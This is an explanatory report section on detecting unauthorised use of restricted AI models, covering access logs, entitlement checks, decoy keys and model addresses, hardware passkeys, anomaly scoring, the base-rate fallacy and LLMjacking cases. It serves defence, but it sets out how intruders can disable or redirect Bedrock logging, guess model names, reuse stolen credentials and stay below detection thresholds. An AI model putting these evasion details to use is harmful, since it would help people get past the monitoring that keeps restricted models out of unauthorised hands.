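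Contractors have reasons not to share detailed logs, which reveal how their staff work and may expose other clients' projects. A contract could limit the shared fields to the person, time, model and request number. These would be enough to find most unauthorised users of a shared account, if the contractor accurately records who uses it.

### Use that leaves no usable record

Even a developer with good logs has no usable record of some kinds of use.

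- A developer or outside evaluator may run a model on a test system that nobody has connected to the normal logs. Unreleased models spend much of their time on such systems, and the people with access to them may be contractors.
- A customer may switch on logging and still miss some requests. Bedrock's per-request log covers only one of the service's two addresses for sending requests. Requests to the other, called bedrock-mantle, don't appear in it.
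- Several people may use one service account, a sign-in meant for a program. The log then has an entry for every request, but the entries can't tell an approved engineer from the friend she gave the password to.
- An approved user may pass on what the model writes. If the engineer emails a working exploit to an outsider, the developer's log shows only her own permitted request. A customer's application can have the same effect if it stores answers and gives them to the next person who asks the same question.
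- A thief can run stolen weights elsewhere, as described earlier.

Better record-keeping would solve only some of these problems. A developer can require individual accounts and connect its test systems to its logs. But it can't log an email in which one person sends a model's outputs to another, so limits on sharing outputs depend mostly on contracts and the customer's own controls. Strictly speaking, the recipient hasn't accessed the model, but they have received some of what the restriction was meant to withhold.

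### Protecting the log from the people who run it

The people who administer a log can often change it, and one of them may be the person whose misuse it records. Bedrock customers have to store the per-request log in the same AWS account that makes the requests, so anyone with full control of that account also controls the log. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a published detection rule, describes how an intruder can exploit this by deleting the logging configuration or redirecting the log to a storage location that nobody watches. Either takes a single command. The rule therefore flags any change to the configuration as suspicious. Legitimate changes by administrators will cause false alarms, but in most companies these should be rare enough to check one by one.

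Append-only storage lets people add entries but not edit or delete them. TechTarget's guide recommends it for records kept for regulators, with later additions allowed only as attachments. This kind of storage protects old entries from an administrator who wants to cover something up, but it can't stop that administrator from turning off logging for future requests.

Separation of duties means that the people who use or administer the model do not also control its log. Prowler, a maker of cloud-security checks, recommends this for Bedrock, along with encrypting the log and giving as few people as possible access to it. A bank could copy each entry to a second AWS account run by a different team. Google's copies of Mythos and Fable traffic also provide some separation, because Google stores them outside the customer's account and does not encrypt them with the customer's keys. A dishonest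 administrator at the bank therefore cannot delete them or make them unreadable by withdrawing a key.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change in the text gives a completely different code. In a chained log, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the resulting code. If somebody changes entry 500, the stored *h*₅₀₀ no longer matches it, and a corrected *h*₅₀₀ would not match *h*₅₀₁. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every code from *h*₅₀₀ to the end of the log.

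A computer can do that in seconds, so a chain that stays under one administrator's control gives little protection. The log's owner also has to send the latest code regularly to someone else, such as an auditor or the developer. If the bank does this every hour, an administrator can secretly alter only the entries written since the last code was sent. A later check would reveal changes to older entries, but somebody needs a separate copy to restore the originals.

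These tamper-proofing methods preserve what the system recorded but add no information to it. If an entry names only a shared account, preserving it won't show which person used the model. The methods also don't help with requests that were never logged.

Billing records can help to find missing log entries, because providers count the tokens in each request to charge for them. Suppose the bank's log for November adds up to 25 million tokens and its bill to 40 million. Requests totalling roughly 15 million tokens left no entry in the log, perhaps because they went through an address that the log doesn't cover. The bank can't tell from the bill alone who sent them.

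## Checking each request against the list of permitted users

The simplest way to find unauthorised users in an access log is to compare every request for the restricted model with the list of permitted users and flag the requests that don't match. This check doesn't use the content of the prompts, and its success depends on how complete and current the list is.

### The comparison, step by step

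An entitlement is an account's permission to use a particular model. For each request, a program does the following:

1. Find the account that the credential belongs to. If there is none, flag the request.
2. Find the organisation that the account belongs to. If the developer has not approved it, flag the request.
3. Find the account's entitlements. If they do not include this model, flag the request.
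4. If the log names a person, check that the organisation still lists them as a user.
5. If the organisation has registered its networks, check that the request came from one of them.
6. If the approval covers one purpose, check that the request came from the workspace set up for it.

Steps 4 to 6 often lack data. The bank's test program, for example, signs in without naming an engineer, so step 4 gives neither a match nor a mismatch. The developer has to decide in advance how to treat such results. If it lets them pass, the step doesn't check automated requests, and if it flags them, every nightly job at the bank sets off an alarm. Step 6 is weak even with good data, because a workspace's name shows only what the bank said it would do there, which may differ from what somebody is doing.

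The first three steps repeat the authentication and authorisation that took place before the model answered. Repeating them is useful only if the second check uses a separate list. If a wrong setting lets a contractor's accounts use every model, a detector that reads the same setting will treat that access as permitted. The second list should therefore come from the developer's record of whom it vetted and approved for each model.

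### Five requests

In this invented example, a developer has approved a bank for its restricted model. The developer has also hired a contractor but approved it only for two older models. Five requests for the restricted model arrive on a Monday evening.

| Request | What the access log shows | What the list shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A key that belongs to no account | Nothing | Flagged at step 1 |
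| 2 | A valid account at the contractor | Entitled to the two older models only | Flagged at step 3 |
| 3 | Ana's account at the bank, from an unknown network | Ana is entitled; the bank registered only its office network | Flagged at step 5 |
| 4 | Ben's account at the bank, from the office network | Ben left on Friday | Flagged at step 4 |
| 5 | Carla's account at the bank, from the office network | Carla is entitled | Not flagged, although a friend is using her laptop |

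The four flags differ in how strongly they suggest unauthorised access. Request 1 never reached the model and may have come from a forgotten script with an expired key, though a burst of such failures could mean someone is trying out stolen keys. Request 2 is much more serious if the model answered it, because then either the permission check failed or the list is wrong, and the developer has to correct one of them. Request 3 probably means Ana is working from home. If 2,000 people have access and 1% of them connect from an unregistered network each day, the developer gets 20 alerts like this a day, nearly all of them harmless.

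The developer can catch request 4 only if the bank has told it that Ben left. If the bank sends an updated staff list every Wednesday, Ben's account will look valid for five days after he left. The bank knew on Friday, so it could run this check better than the developer.

Request 5 passes because every recorded detail is correct. Updating the list more often would not help, because Carla is entitled to use the model. Detecting the friend would require statistical methods that examine how the account is used.

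### Mistakes in the permissions

Many entitlement errors come from routine oversights. An administrator gives a contractor permission for "all models" when only three models exist, none of them restricted, and six months later the developer adds a fourth that is restricted. An engineer gets access for a week's test and nobody removes it afterwards. A team puts a new model online before connecting it to the permission check.

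A developer can look for these errors before anyone exploits them by checking permissions instead of requests. This means comparing the accounts that the system's settings allow to use the model with the accounts that the developer has approved. Approved users who can't get in will complain, but people who have access by mistake may never mention it. A program can take seconds to list every account that has access without approval, and a restricted model should have none.

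The public record does not show whether the contractor's account was entitled to use Claude Mythos Preview. If it was not, the April access was like request 2, which a fixed rule can block or flag. If it was, the access was like request 5.

A network check might have caught group members who signed in from home, even if they used a permitted account, as long as the contractor had registered its networks and passed on each user's IP address. It would not have caught anyone who worked through the contractor's own connection.

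### Learning the rules from past traffic

A company without a reliable list might try to work out from its logs who normally does what. *BacAlarm* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks in API traffic for people exploiting "broken access control", security researchers' term for faults that let users do things without permission. In one example, a user steals another person's session cookie, the piece of data that keeps someone signed in. He tries it on several addresses, reads the victim's data and then goes back to his own cookie. The switching between identities looks abnormal, even though each request looks normal by itself.

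Real recordings of such attacks are scarce, partly because privacy law limits the use of customers' traffic. BacAlarm therefore generates its own. It extracts a catalogue of valid requests from an application's logs, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 uses this catalogue to write sequences of requests. About half of the sequences imitate ordinary users, and the rest imitate people exceeding their permissions. The system sends the sequences to the application and discards those that fail for irrelevant reasons, such as a badly formed request. The researchers trained the detector on 500 sequences for each application.

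The detector measures, among other things, how surprising each request is after the ones before it:

*S*ₜ = −log *P*(*E*ₜ | *E*₁, …, *E*ₜ₋₁)

Here *E*ₜ is the *t*th request in a sequence and *P* is its probability under a model of ordinary traffic. A step that ordinary users almost never take gets a high score. BacAlarm averages the scores, with more weight on later requests, and adds measures such as the number of different addresses and the variety of response codes. Two classifiers, one based on decision trees and the other a small neural network, then together determine whether to raise an alarm.

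The researchers tested BacAlarm on Humhub, a social network for organisations, and Memos, a note-taking program, both with known security flaws. The eight test sets contained 45,765 requests. On average, 94.7% of BacAlarm's alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of violations found, was 81.6%. According to the paper, this was about 21 points higher than the next best method, although older detectors beat BacAlarm on two of the eight sets.

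One of the methods it beat, IVD-HTTP, is closer to a permitted-user list. It infers from old logs which users normally access which resources and flags all other access. Its average F1 score was only 26.3%, and on two of the Memos sets it flagged every sequence, legitimate or not. A list learned from traffic also treats an intruder who was present from the start as normal, a problem these tests did not measure. The Discord group reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so there may have been little or no clean traffic from outside customers to learn from.

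Yang and colleagues also ran BacAlarm alongside the two applications' built-in permission checks. On Humhub, the share of violations caught rose from 60% to 96% with no false alarms. On Memos, it rose from 60% to 98.3%, but the share of legitimate sequences wrongly flagged rose from zero to 14.7%. The Memos comparison is doubtful because the two results probably come from different data. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that violations made up about 10% of the sequences in the test without BacAlarm and about 29% in the test with it.

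The researchers describe companies using BacAlarm on top of their existing controls, often starting with warnings or temporary rate limits, but the data for these tests did not come from live systems. BacAlarm would also need changes to protect a restricted model. A social network has many addresses for different actions, while most requests to a language model go to one or two, so the order of requests reveals less. BacAlarm's training data also excludes requests that got a "not found" response, although such responses are typical of someone guessing a model's address. A simple rule might catch guessing better, such as flagging any account with several "no such model" or "not permitted" responses followed by a success.

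### Decoy credentials and decoy model addresses

A decoy is something no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any use of it is suspicious. Decoys do not require a list of users.

A decoy credential is an API key that looks real but grants no access. A developer can leave one wherever an intruder might search, such as a contractor's shared folder or an old configuration file. If somebody tries the key, the developer learns that an outsider, or an insider who was looking around, has read that file. If each place has a different key, the developer also learns which place leaked. If the files exposed in the Mercor breach had included a decoy key, its first use could have warned the developer that somebody was trying to exploit the stolen data.

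A decoy model address is a plausible name for a model that does not exist. Suppose a developer's model names end in a date, and an intruder knows the pattern but not the date. The developer sets up *d* decoys with other dates, each as believable as the real one. An intruder who tries the names in random order will hit at least one decoy before the real model with probability

*d* / (*d* + 1)

With nine decoys, that is 90%. The decoys have to differ in the part the intruder doesn't know. In April everybody knew the word "Mythos", so a decoy with another name would have done little against someone looking for that model.

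False positives should be rare, but a company's own security scanner may try every key it finds, and an engineer may mistype a model name. The developer has to leave decoys out of the list of available models, because curious legitimate users will try any they see there.

Decoys are useful mainly against people who search or guess. The Discord group reportedly made an educated guess, so a decoy might have caught it, but not if the group's first guess was right. A contractor who knows the model's address, or a friend who borrows a working sign-in, has no reason to use a decoy.

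### Tying requests to a person

A match with the list means little if anyone can copy the credential. Hardware keys make copying very hard. When a user registers one, the device creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that stays inside it and a public key that it gives to the developer. At each sign-in, the developer sends a new random number *r*, and the device returns a signature

*s* = Sign(private key, *r*, website address)

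The developer uses the public key to check that the right device produced the signature *s*. A thief who records *s* can't reuse it, because *r* changes each time. A signature collected by a fake sign-in page is also useless, because the address in it is wrong.

OpenAI tightened the sign-in rules for its cyber programme in two steps. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* required individual members with access to the most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on a stricter sign-in setting. This setting accepted passkeys, which use the signature method just described, but the private key could be stored in software. Some software passkeys sync between a user's devices, so an intruder who takes over the account that syncs them may get a copy. From 1 September, the private key had to be stored in hardware. Members who did not comply could still use ChatGPT but returned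 to the standard level of model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

The rule for organisations is less clear. Yubico (2026), which sells hardware keys, wrote that the September rule covers all members. According to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* and Biometric Update, it covers only individual members. Under the June rule, an organisation could instead declare that its own sign-in system resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their credentials). If that option remains, OpenAI is relying on organisations' word for what may be most of the programme's users.

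An intruder could bypass these protections by persuading support staff to reset a password. According to OpenAI's help page on the setting, its support staff cannot reset passwords or add or remove sign-in methods to restore access while the setting is on. A researcher who loses every key and recovery key may therefore lose the account.

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would check users' government identity documents, as Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes. Together, the identity checks and hardware passkeys connect a document to a person, the person to an account and the account to a device. The link between the person and the device is the weak point because Carla can still lend her key, though she can no longer share access by posting a password in a Discord channel.

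After sign-in, the user's software normally sends a temporary credential with each request, so the hardware key is not needed again until the credential expires. Malicious software on the laptop can steal this credential. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. A stolen one-hour credential works for at most an hour, and for half an hour on average if the theft happens at a random moment. Some systems also tie the credential to a secret on the user's machine, so that a copy does not work elsewhere.

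Short lifetimes also help when someone leaves the bank. If the bank's own sign-in system has to approve each renewal, Ben loses access within an hour of the bank closing his account, even if nobody tells the developer. With an API key that lasts seven days, he could keep using the model for up to a week.

### The nationality order of June 2026

A check against a list can use only the information collected about each user. Anthropic ran into this limit on 12 June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce sent a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, so location could not stand in for nationality. For example, it covered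 a French engineer in Chicago, who would connect from an American network address.

Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter had arrived at 5:21 pm and that the company was disabling the models for everyone to ensure compliance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". In terms of the steps above, Anthropic did not know the nationality of most or all users, and it treated every unknown as a mismatch.

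This explanation is convincing for Fable 5, which was on general release, but less clearly convincing for Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners could use. Anthropic could have asked each partner for a list of its American users, but this would have taken days, and the order allowed no time.

When the government first relaxed the controls, it replaced the missing attribute with one that Anthropic had, the organisation an account belonged to. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The quoted passage mentions employees but not contractors, so an approved company with foreign contractors might still have needed to know who employed each user. Lutnick also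 reserved the right to change the list at any time, and a developer can follow such a rule only if it can update its own list just as quickly. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Some partners kept an older model throughout. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, which should have included Mythos Preview. Reports differ on who could actually use it:

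- The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which retells a Bloomberg report, says that some of the roughly 200 organisations with the preview kept it. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that they had. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join but was then refused.
- heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, also citing Bloomberg, says that ENISA lost access, which implies that it already had it.
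- IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says that "select domestic enterprise partners" kept the preview. Its headline has about 200 firms keeping access, while its opening paragraph describes what roughly 200 firms lost.

It is therefore well established that Cisco and Dragos kept access to the preview, and some others probably did too. The Next Web infers that Anthropic followed the export rule in choosing who had access, because American firms had it and a European agency did not. This fits the known cases, but two companies and one agency are too few to show a pattern, and Anthropic has not published its criteria.

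The order gave companies a reason to collect users' nationality in advance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish nationality. Anthropic had introduced new identity checks at about that time, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reported speculation that the company could use them to admit only people who proved they were US citizens. Such a check would depend on the document used, since a passport shows its holder's nationality and an ordinary driving licence usually does not. If users get access through an employer, Anthropic would also need information from that employer, because an organisation's name, address and registration number don't show the nationality of its staff.

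## Detecting unusual use of a valid account

Anomaly detection flags use that differs from the normal use of an account or similar accounts. It might flag the friend who uses Carla's laptop, whom a list check cannot catch, if the friend works at different hours from Carla or sends far more requests. A flag is only grounds for suspicion, because approved users change their habits too.

Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces the idea of looking for unusual use of a valid account to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson on "masqueraders", people who use a computer under someone else's identity. Anderson reasoned that a masquerader's activity adds to the real user's, so audit records should show use at abnormal times, in abnormal amounts, or of programs and data the real user doesn't normally access.

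### Choosing what to measure

The first step is to turn the access log into features, which are numbers or categories that describe how people use an account. Each feature can change for innocent reasons.

| Feature | Example of a departure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Ten times the usual number of tokens in a day | A deadline, or a new automated job |
| Hours | Requests at 3 am | A night shift |
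| Location | A first connection from another country | A business trip |
| Client software | A browser, on an account that has only used a Python library | A new laptop |
| Models called | A first request to a restricted model | A new project |
| Failed requests | A run of "not permitted" responses | A wrong setting |

Volume is the easiest feature to collect, because providers count tokens for billing. Ansari lists an Anthropic interface that breaks usage down by workspace, API key and model, so a customer can monitor its own volume without reading any prompts.

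Checking whether a surge in tokens came from a new country can take more work because it can require two logs. On Bedrock, the network address is in CloudTrail and the token counts are in the per-request log, as sample entries show in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), a report by the cloud security company Sysdig.

### Scoring a departure

The next step is to learn a baseline, a summary of normal use, from past records. For a number such as daily requests, the simplest baseline is the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the mean. The score for a new day is

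*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

where *x* is that day's count. Suppose Carla's account has averaged 120 requests a day with a standard deviation of 30. A day with 240 requests scores

*z* = (240 − 120) / 30 = 4

Ana's account also averages 120 requests, but her work is irregular and the standard deviation is 80. A jump to 240 requests therefore scores only 1.5, which is ordinary for her account even though the same jump is suspicious on Carla's.

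If daily counts followed a bell curve, a score above 3 would occur by chance about once in 740 days. A threshold of 3 would probably produce false alarms more often than that for security testers, because a tester may do little for a week and then scan a whole application overnight.

Categories such as country or client software need a different score, based on rarity:

score = −log *p*(attribute | account)

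Here *p* is the share of the account's past requests that had the attribute. If 99% of Carla's requests came from a Python library and 1% from a browser, a library request scores −log 0.99 = 0.01 and a browser request scores −log 0.01 = 4.6, using natural logarithms.

This formula fails when an attribute is completely new, because *p* is then zero and the score is infinite. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe a solution used at CrowdStrike, an American security company, for customers' accounts on its platform. They estimate the probability as

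*p* = (*N*(attribute, user) + α) / (*N*(user) + 1)

where each *N* is a count of past events. The small number α is the number of times something new has appeared for that user, divided by the number of events. A person who often changes browser therefore gets a lower score for one more change. With 399 past events, a new browser scores about 11.3 for someone who has changed twice before and 8.3 for someone who has changed 40 times.

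### The account's own past and its peers

A detector can compare an account with its own history or with similar accounts. Each comparison finds things that the other misses.

An account's history reveals a change of user if the two people behave differently. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) tested this in an online game, where one person sometimes plays under another's name, by comparing each account's last 5 matches with the 20 before them. The threshold flagged the 15 highest-scoring accounts out of 100, and 8 of 10 accounts in which the researchers had planted a change of behaviour scored above it. The clearest signs were changes in the player's choice of role and position. The study did not establish who was playing on the other flagged accounts, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

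Comparing an account with similar accounts is useful when it has no history or when its history is strange. An account that has always sent 500 requests a day looks normal compared with its own past. If similar accounts average 100 a day with a standard deviation of 40, it is 10 standard deviations above their average, which is a good reason to ask what the account is for.

Choosing the peers is difficult. A malware analyst and a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with the owner's consent) may use the same restricted model very differently. If the developer puts them in one group, use within the group varies so much that little looks unusual. Some narrower groups may contain only three accounts, so one unusual member distorts the mean.

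The level of detail also matters when a detector compares an account's activity with its own past. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detectors on a simulated technology company. The detectors missed bulk data theft that was visible in only one log until Canale added a separate baseline for each user, database table and hour of the day, which caught 29 of 39 cases.

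For a restricted model, the developer can score each person's use instead of each organisation's, counting how many standard deviations it is from the average. Suppose a bank uses an average of 5 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 1 million. An outsider who adds 100,000 tokens raises the bank's score by only 0.1, which nobody would notice. If those tokens go through the account of one engineer who averages 50,000 a day with a standard deviation of 20,000, her score rises by 5. But the developer often doesn't have the records naming each person that this calculation requires.

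### From scores to alerts

A detector usually combines several scores. Adding the rarity scores is reasonable if the attributes are independent, but often they are not. For example, an engineer on a business trip logs in from a new country and a new network at unusual hours, and a simple sum counts that one trip as three warnings.

Unusual activity can also be harmless. Drew and colleagues give the example of an uncommon company VPN (a service that routes traffic through another network). Their system first uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate an event from the rest. Unusual events need fewer splits. The system then adds points for signs that investigators consider bad, such as a suspicious VPN or a link to a known attacker, and subtracts points for signs they consider good.

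Canale's best methods give less weight to warnings that occur often. A signal of strength *s* that normally fires *f* times a day counts as

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

so a warning that fires 10 times a day has half its original weight, and one that fires 90 times has a tenth. With this discount, one of his detectors found 49% of the simulated attacks before it had raised ten false alarms a day. With a weaker discount, the same kind of detector found 10%.

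The last step is to set a threshold above which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also wrongly flags more approved users. CrowdStrike's team based its threshold on how many alerts its investigators could handle. This is practical, but a busy team may miss an intruder whose score falls just below the threshold.

### An intruder who is there from the first day

A baseline shows what is normal only if the records behind it are mostly clean. Suppose a contractor's employee sends 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and a group of friends starts adding 60 more through the same account. If the detector has a month of clean records, the first day with the friends scores

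*z* = (160 − 100) / 15 = 4

If the friends use the account from the first day, its mean daily count is 160 and an ordinary day scores about zero. The only visible change may come when they stop using it and the count falls to 100.

The Discord group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on launch day, so a baseline built from the account's use of the model would have included the group's requests.

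A developer could instead use the account's history with older models. Past location, hours and client software should still be fairly good guides to how the account will use a new model. Past volume is a poor guide, because many customers try a new model heavily in its first week and a detector would flag most of them. Comparing the account with its peers works better for volume, because an account whose use triples at launch does not stand out if every evaluator's use triples. The comparison would help less if the intruders' use resembled ordinary evaluation work, or if the contractor's staff all shared one account.

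Developers can also prevent a detector from learning certain behaviour as normal. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues trained a detector on CloudTrail logs in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026). They noticed that if an account got many "access denied" errors during the training period, any detector trained on those logs would treat such errors as routine. They therefore trained theirs to give known warning signs a suspicious score however common they were. This would help detect an intruder who had caused a run of errors, but not one who made only successful requests from a familiar network, since none of those requests is a warning sign in itself.

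The same problem can develop later if a detector keeps updating its baseline, because any activity that continues gradually becomes part of that baseline. Nandan and colleagues' detector missed a person deleting a storage area by hand, which an expert considered a medium risk. The account had already done several other things to the same storage area, so the detector treated the deletion as a repeat. A developer can reduce this problem by also comparing current use with older baselines.

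### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if intruders are rare. Suppose a developer has 10,000 accounts, 5 of which are compromised. Its detector scores each account once a day, flags 90% of the compromised accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. On an average day it raises

5 × 0.9 = 4.5 true alerts

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alerts

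Only about 4% of the alerts are real. In general, the share of real alerts is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the proportion of accounts that are compromised, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. People who forget to take π into account commit what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 1999. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so that 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. If a detector flags all of these and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the others, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it detects only 70% of the intrusion records, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other records, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded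 that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. He thought that operators who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

He acknowledged that his numbers were assumptions, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. In the example with 10,000 accounts, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases the share of alerts that are real only from 4.3% to 4.8%. To make half the alerts real, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.045%.

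Scoring a day's use of an account as a whole is usually better than scoring each request separately. If the developer scored single requests at the same 1% false-positive rate, an engineer who sends 200 requests a day would set off an average of two false alarms a day.

#### What a small rollout gains

A restricted model has fewer accounts, and the effect depends on how many intruders remain.

| Release | Accounts | Compromised | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real |
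|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Small, same number of intruders | 500 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 48% |
| Small, same proportion of intruders | 500 | 0.25 on average | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |

The last row is more realistic if leaks come mainly from careless or dishonest users, because fewer users then mean fewer leaks. The middle row is more realistic if outsiders choose a target for its value and keep trying until they get in. Restricting a model may itself attract such people, so the real situation is probably somewhere between the two rows.

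The developer gains in either case, because it has only 5 to 10 alerts a day to check. At 20 minutes each, 5 alerts take less than two hours, while the large release's 104 alerts take about 35 hours. An investigator with five alerts can phone each account holder and ask whether they were working last night. The developer can also use a lower threshold. If it accepts a false-positive rate of 4%, it gets about 20 false alerts a day and may catch intruders the stricter threshold would miss.

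In Canale's simulation, the share of attacks found halved when he made the company ten times larger but kept the limit of ten false alarms a day.

A detector that checks an account daily also has 14 chances to flag it during two weeks of access. If the chance of an alert were 10% each day, and the days were independent, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. The true figure is probably lower, because an account that looks ordinary one day is likely to look ordinary the next.

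This advantage shrinks as programmes grow. OpenAI's Daybreak, with thousands of participants, is already closer in size to the large release than the small one. A small release also has fewer peer accounts for comparison, so its false-positive rate may be higher than 1%.

### Stolen cloud credentials

The best-documented cases of outsiders running models on valid accounts involve stolen cloud credentials. Sysdig calls this "LLMjacking". The models in these cases were commercially available, but somebody using a restricted model with a stolen key should leave similar traces in the log.

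Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described the first case that Sysdig found. Thieves took cloud credentials from a computer running software with a known flaw and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through them. They also had a tool for checking whether stolen credentials worked on ten AI services, and signs of forwarding software suggested that they meant to sell access. Brucato estimated the worst-case cost to a victim from the limits and prices for Claude 2 at the time:

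500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This is a maximum, not a loss that any victim reported. It corresponds to 2.9 billion tokens a day, far more than most customers use.

Sysdig's later report gives the number of calls attackers made to Bedrock while its researchers watched for several months in 2024. The attackers usually made hundreds of requests a day, but they sent 61,000 within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. Those two days accounted for nearly 90% of the roughly 85,000 requests. Almost any volume threshold would have flagged both days. The days with hundreds of requests would have stood out on an account that normally made none, but perhaps not on a busy company's account.

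An experiment by the security firm Permiso in the same year shows how long low-volume use can last. SC Media reported that the researchers set up a Bedrock account and deliberately leaked its key on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, whoever took the key used the account to run a sexual role-playing chat service. The Stack reported that AWS blocked this use about 35 hours after the number of attempts rose into the thousands. By then, about 42 days had passed since the first malicious use of the key.

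The timing suggests that AWS reacted to the rise in volume, although neither company appears to have said what triggered the block. If so, AWS acted on heavy use within a day and a half but had not acted on some 40 days of lighter use. AWS told SC Media that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice to test a very specific scenario, and that no customers had been at risk. This response is reasonable, since a real customer could have noticed the activity on its bill or in its own logs. But the bait account should also have been an easy case, because it had no legitimate traffic to hide the intruders' requests.

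Permiso found that attacks on services like Bedrock had risen markedly over six months, especially after companies accidentally exposed their keys online (Krebs on Security, 2024). AWS then added Bedrock to the services it restricts when it finds an exposed key, according to The Stack. Because the exposed key triggers the restriction, AWS can act before an attacker's first request, without waiting for unusual volume. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) recommends that companies immediately replace any key they know they have exposed and check its past use for odd hours, high volume and unexpected locations.

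In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Sysdig strategist Crystal Morin said that an attacker who isn't using very large numbers of tokens "might fly under the radar", while one using 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike. She recommended limits on spending and activity. Such limits cap the damage from a surge but don't stop unauthorised use that stays within them.

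Known cases probably overstate how noticeable intruders are. Researchers learn about LLMjacking mostly from bait accounts and from victims with enormous bills, and people who resell access have a reason to use as much as they can. The people in the Discord channel were reportedly few and built simple websites. The number of requests they made may have been closer to that of the quiet weeks in Permiso's experiment than to the 61,000 that Sysdig saw in one morning or afternoon.

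### How well detectors work on real accounts

No published study appears to measure detection and false-positive rates on a model API's account logs. Zhang and colleagues described monitoring deployed language-model applications as largely unexplored. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of accounts.

CrowdStrike's study is probably the closest match, because it concerns customer accounts on a commercial platform with API access. Drew and colleagues looked for "product abuse", which includes both outsiders who have taken over an account and customers who use the platform to test attacks. Their system found 11 of 28 known cases (39%) from three months, while the existing high-priority rules found 1. The team had tuned the system on the same data, so this comparison may overstate its advantage.

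A five-month trial on new data provides a fairer test. Investigators reviewed 173 alerts from the new system and 1,925 from the rules. The new system found 23 real cases, 19 of which had not appeared in the high-priority rule alerts. The rules found more cases in total, 71, but also produced about 1,850 false alerts.

Nandan and colleagues, who also worked with CrowdStrike, tested their detector on the CloudTrail logs of five organisations. They trained it on about 57 days of records and tested it on the next three days. An expert then judged every alert. In the table, an alert counts as real if the expert saw at least a low security risk.

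| Detector | Alerts reviewed | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues, new system | 173 | 23 | 13% |
| Drew and colleagues, rules | 1,925 | 71 | 4% |
| Nandan and colleagues, new detector | 1,066 | 124 | 12% |
| Nandan and colleagues, rules | 3,358 | 76 | 2% |

In both studies, machine learning made the alerts several times more reliable, but about seven in eight were still false. The figures from Nandan and colleagues also overstate how useful the alerts were, because 114 of the 124 real alerts were only low risks, such as somebody reading a configuration. Neither study measured how many real cases the detectors missed, because nobody checked the events that raised no alert.

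Some published results are much better, usually on data that the researchers made themselves. *Trackly* (2026) describes a system that checks for new devices, new countries and "impossible travel", meaning two sign-ins that would require the user to have travelled faster than 1,000 km/h. The system found 1,955 of 2,000 artificial anomalies (98%). The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 2.25%, but this appears to be a mistake, because the 45 "false positives" are the same 45 anomalies that the system missed, in every category of the results. The test is therefore little help in estimating how often the system would wrongly flag legitimate users.

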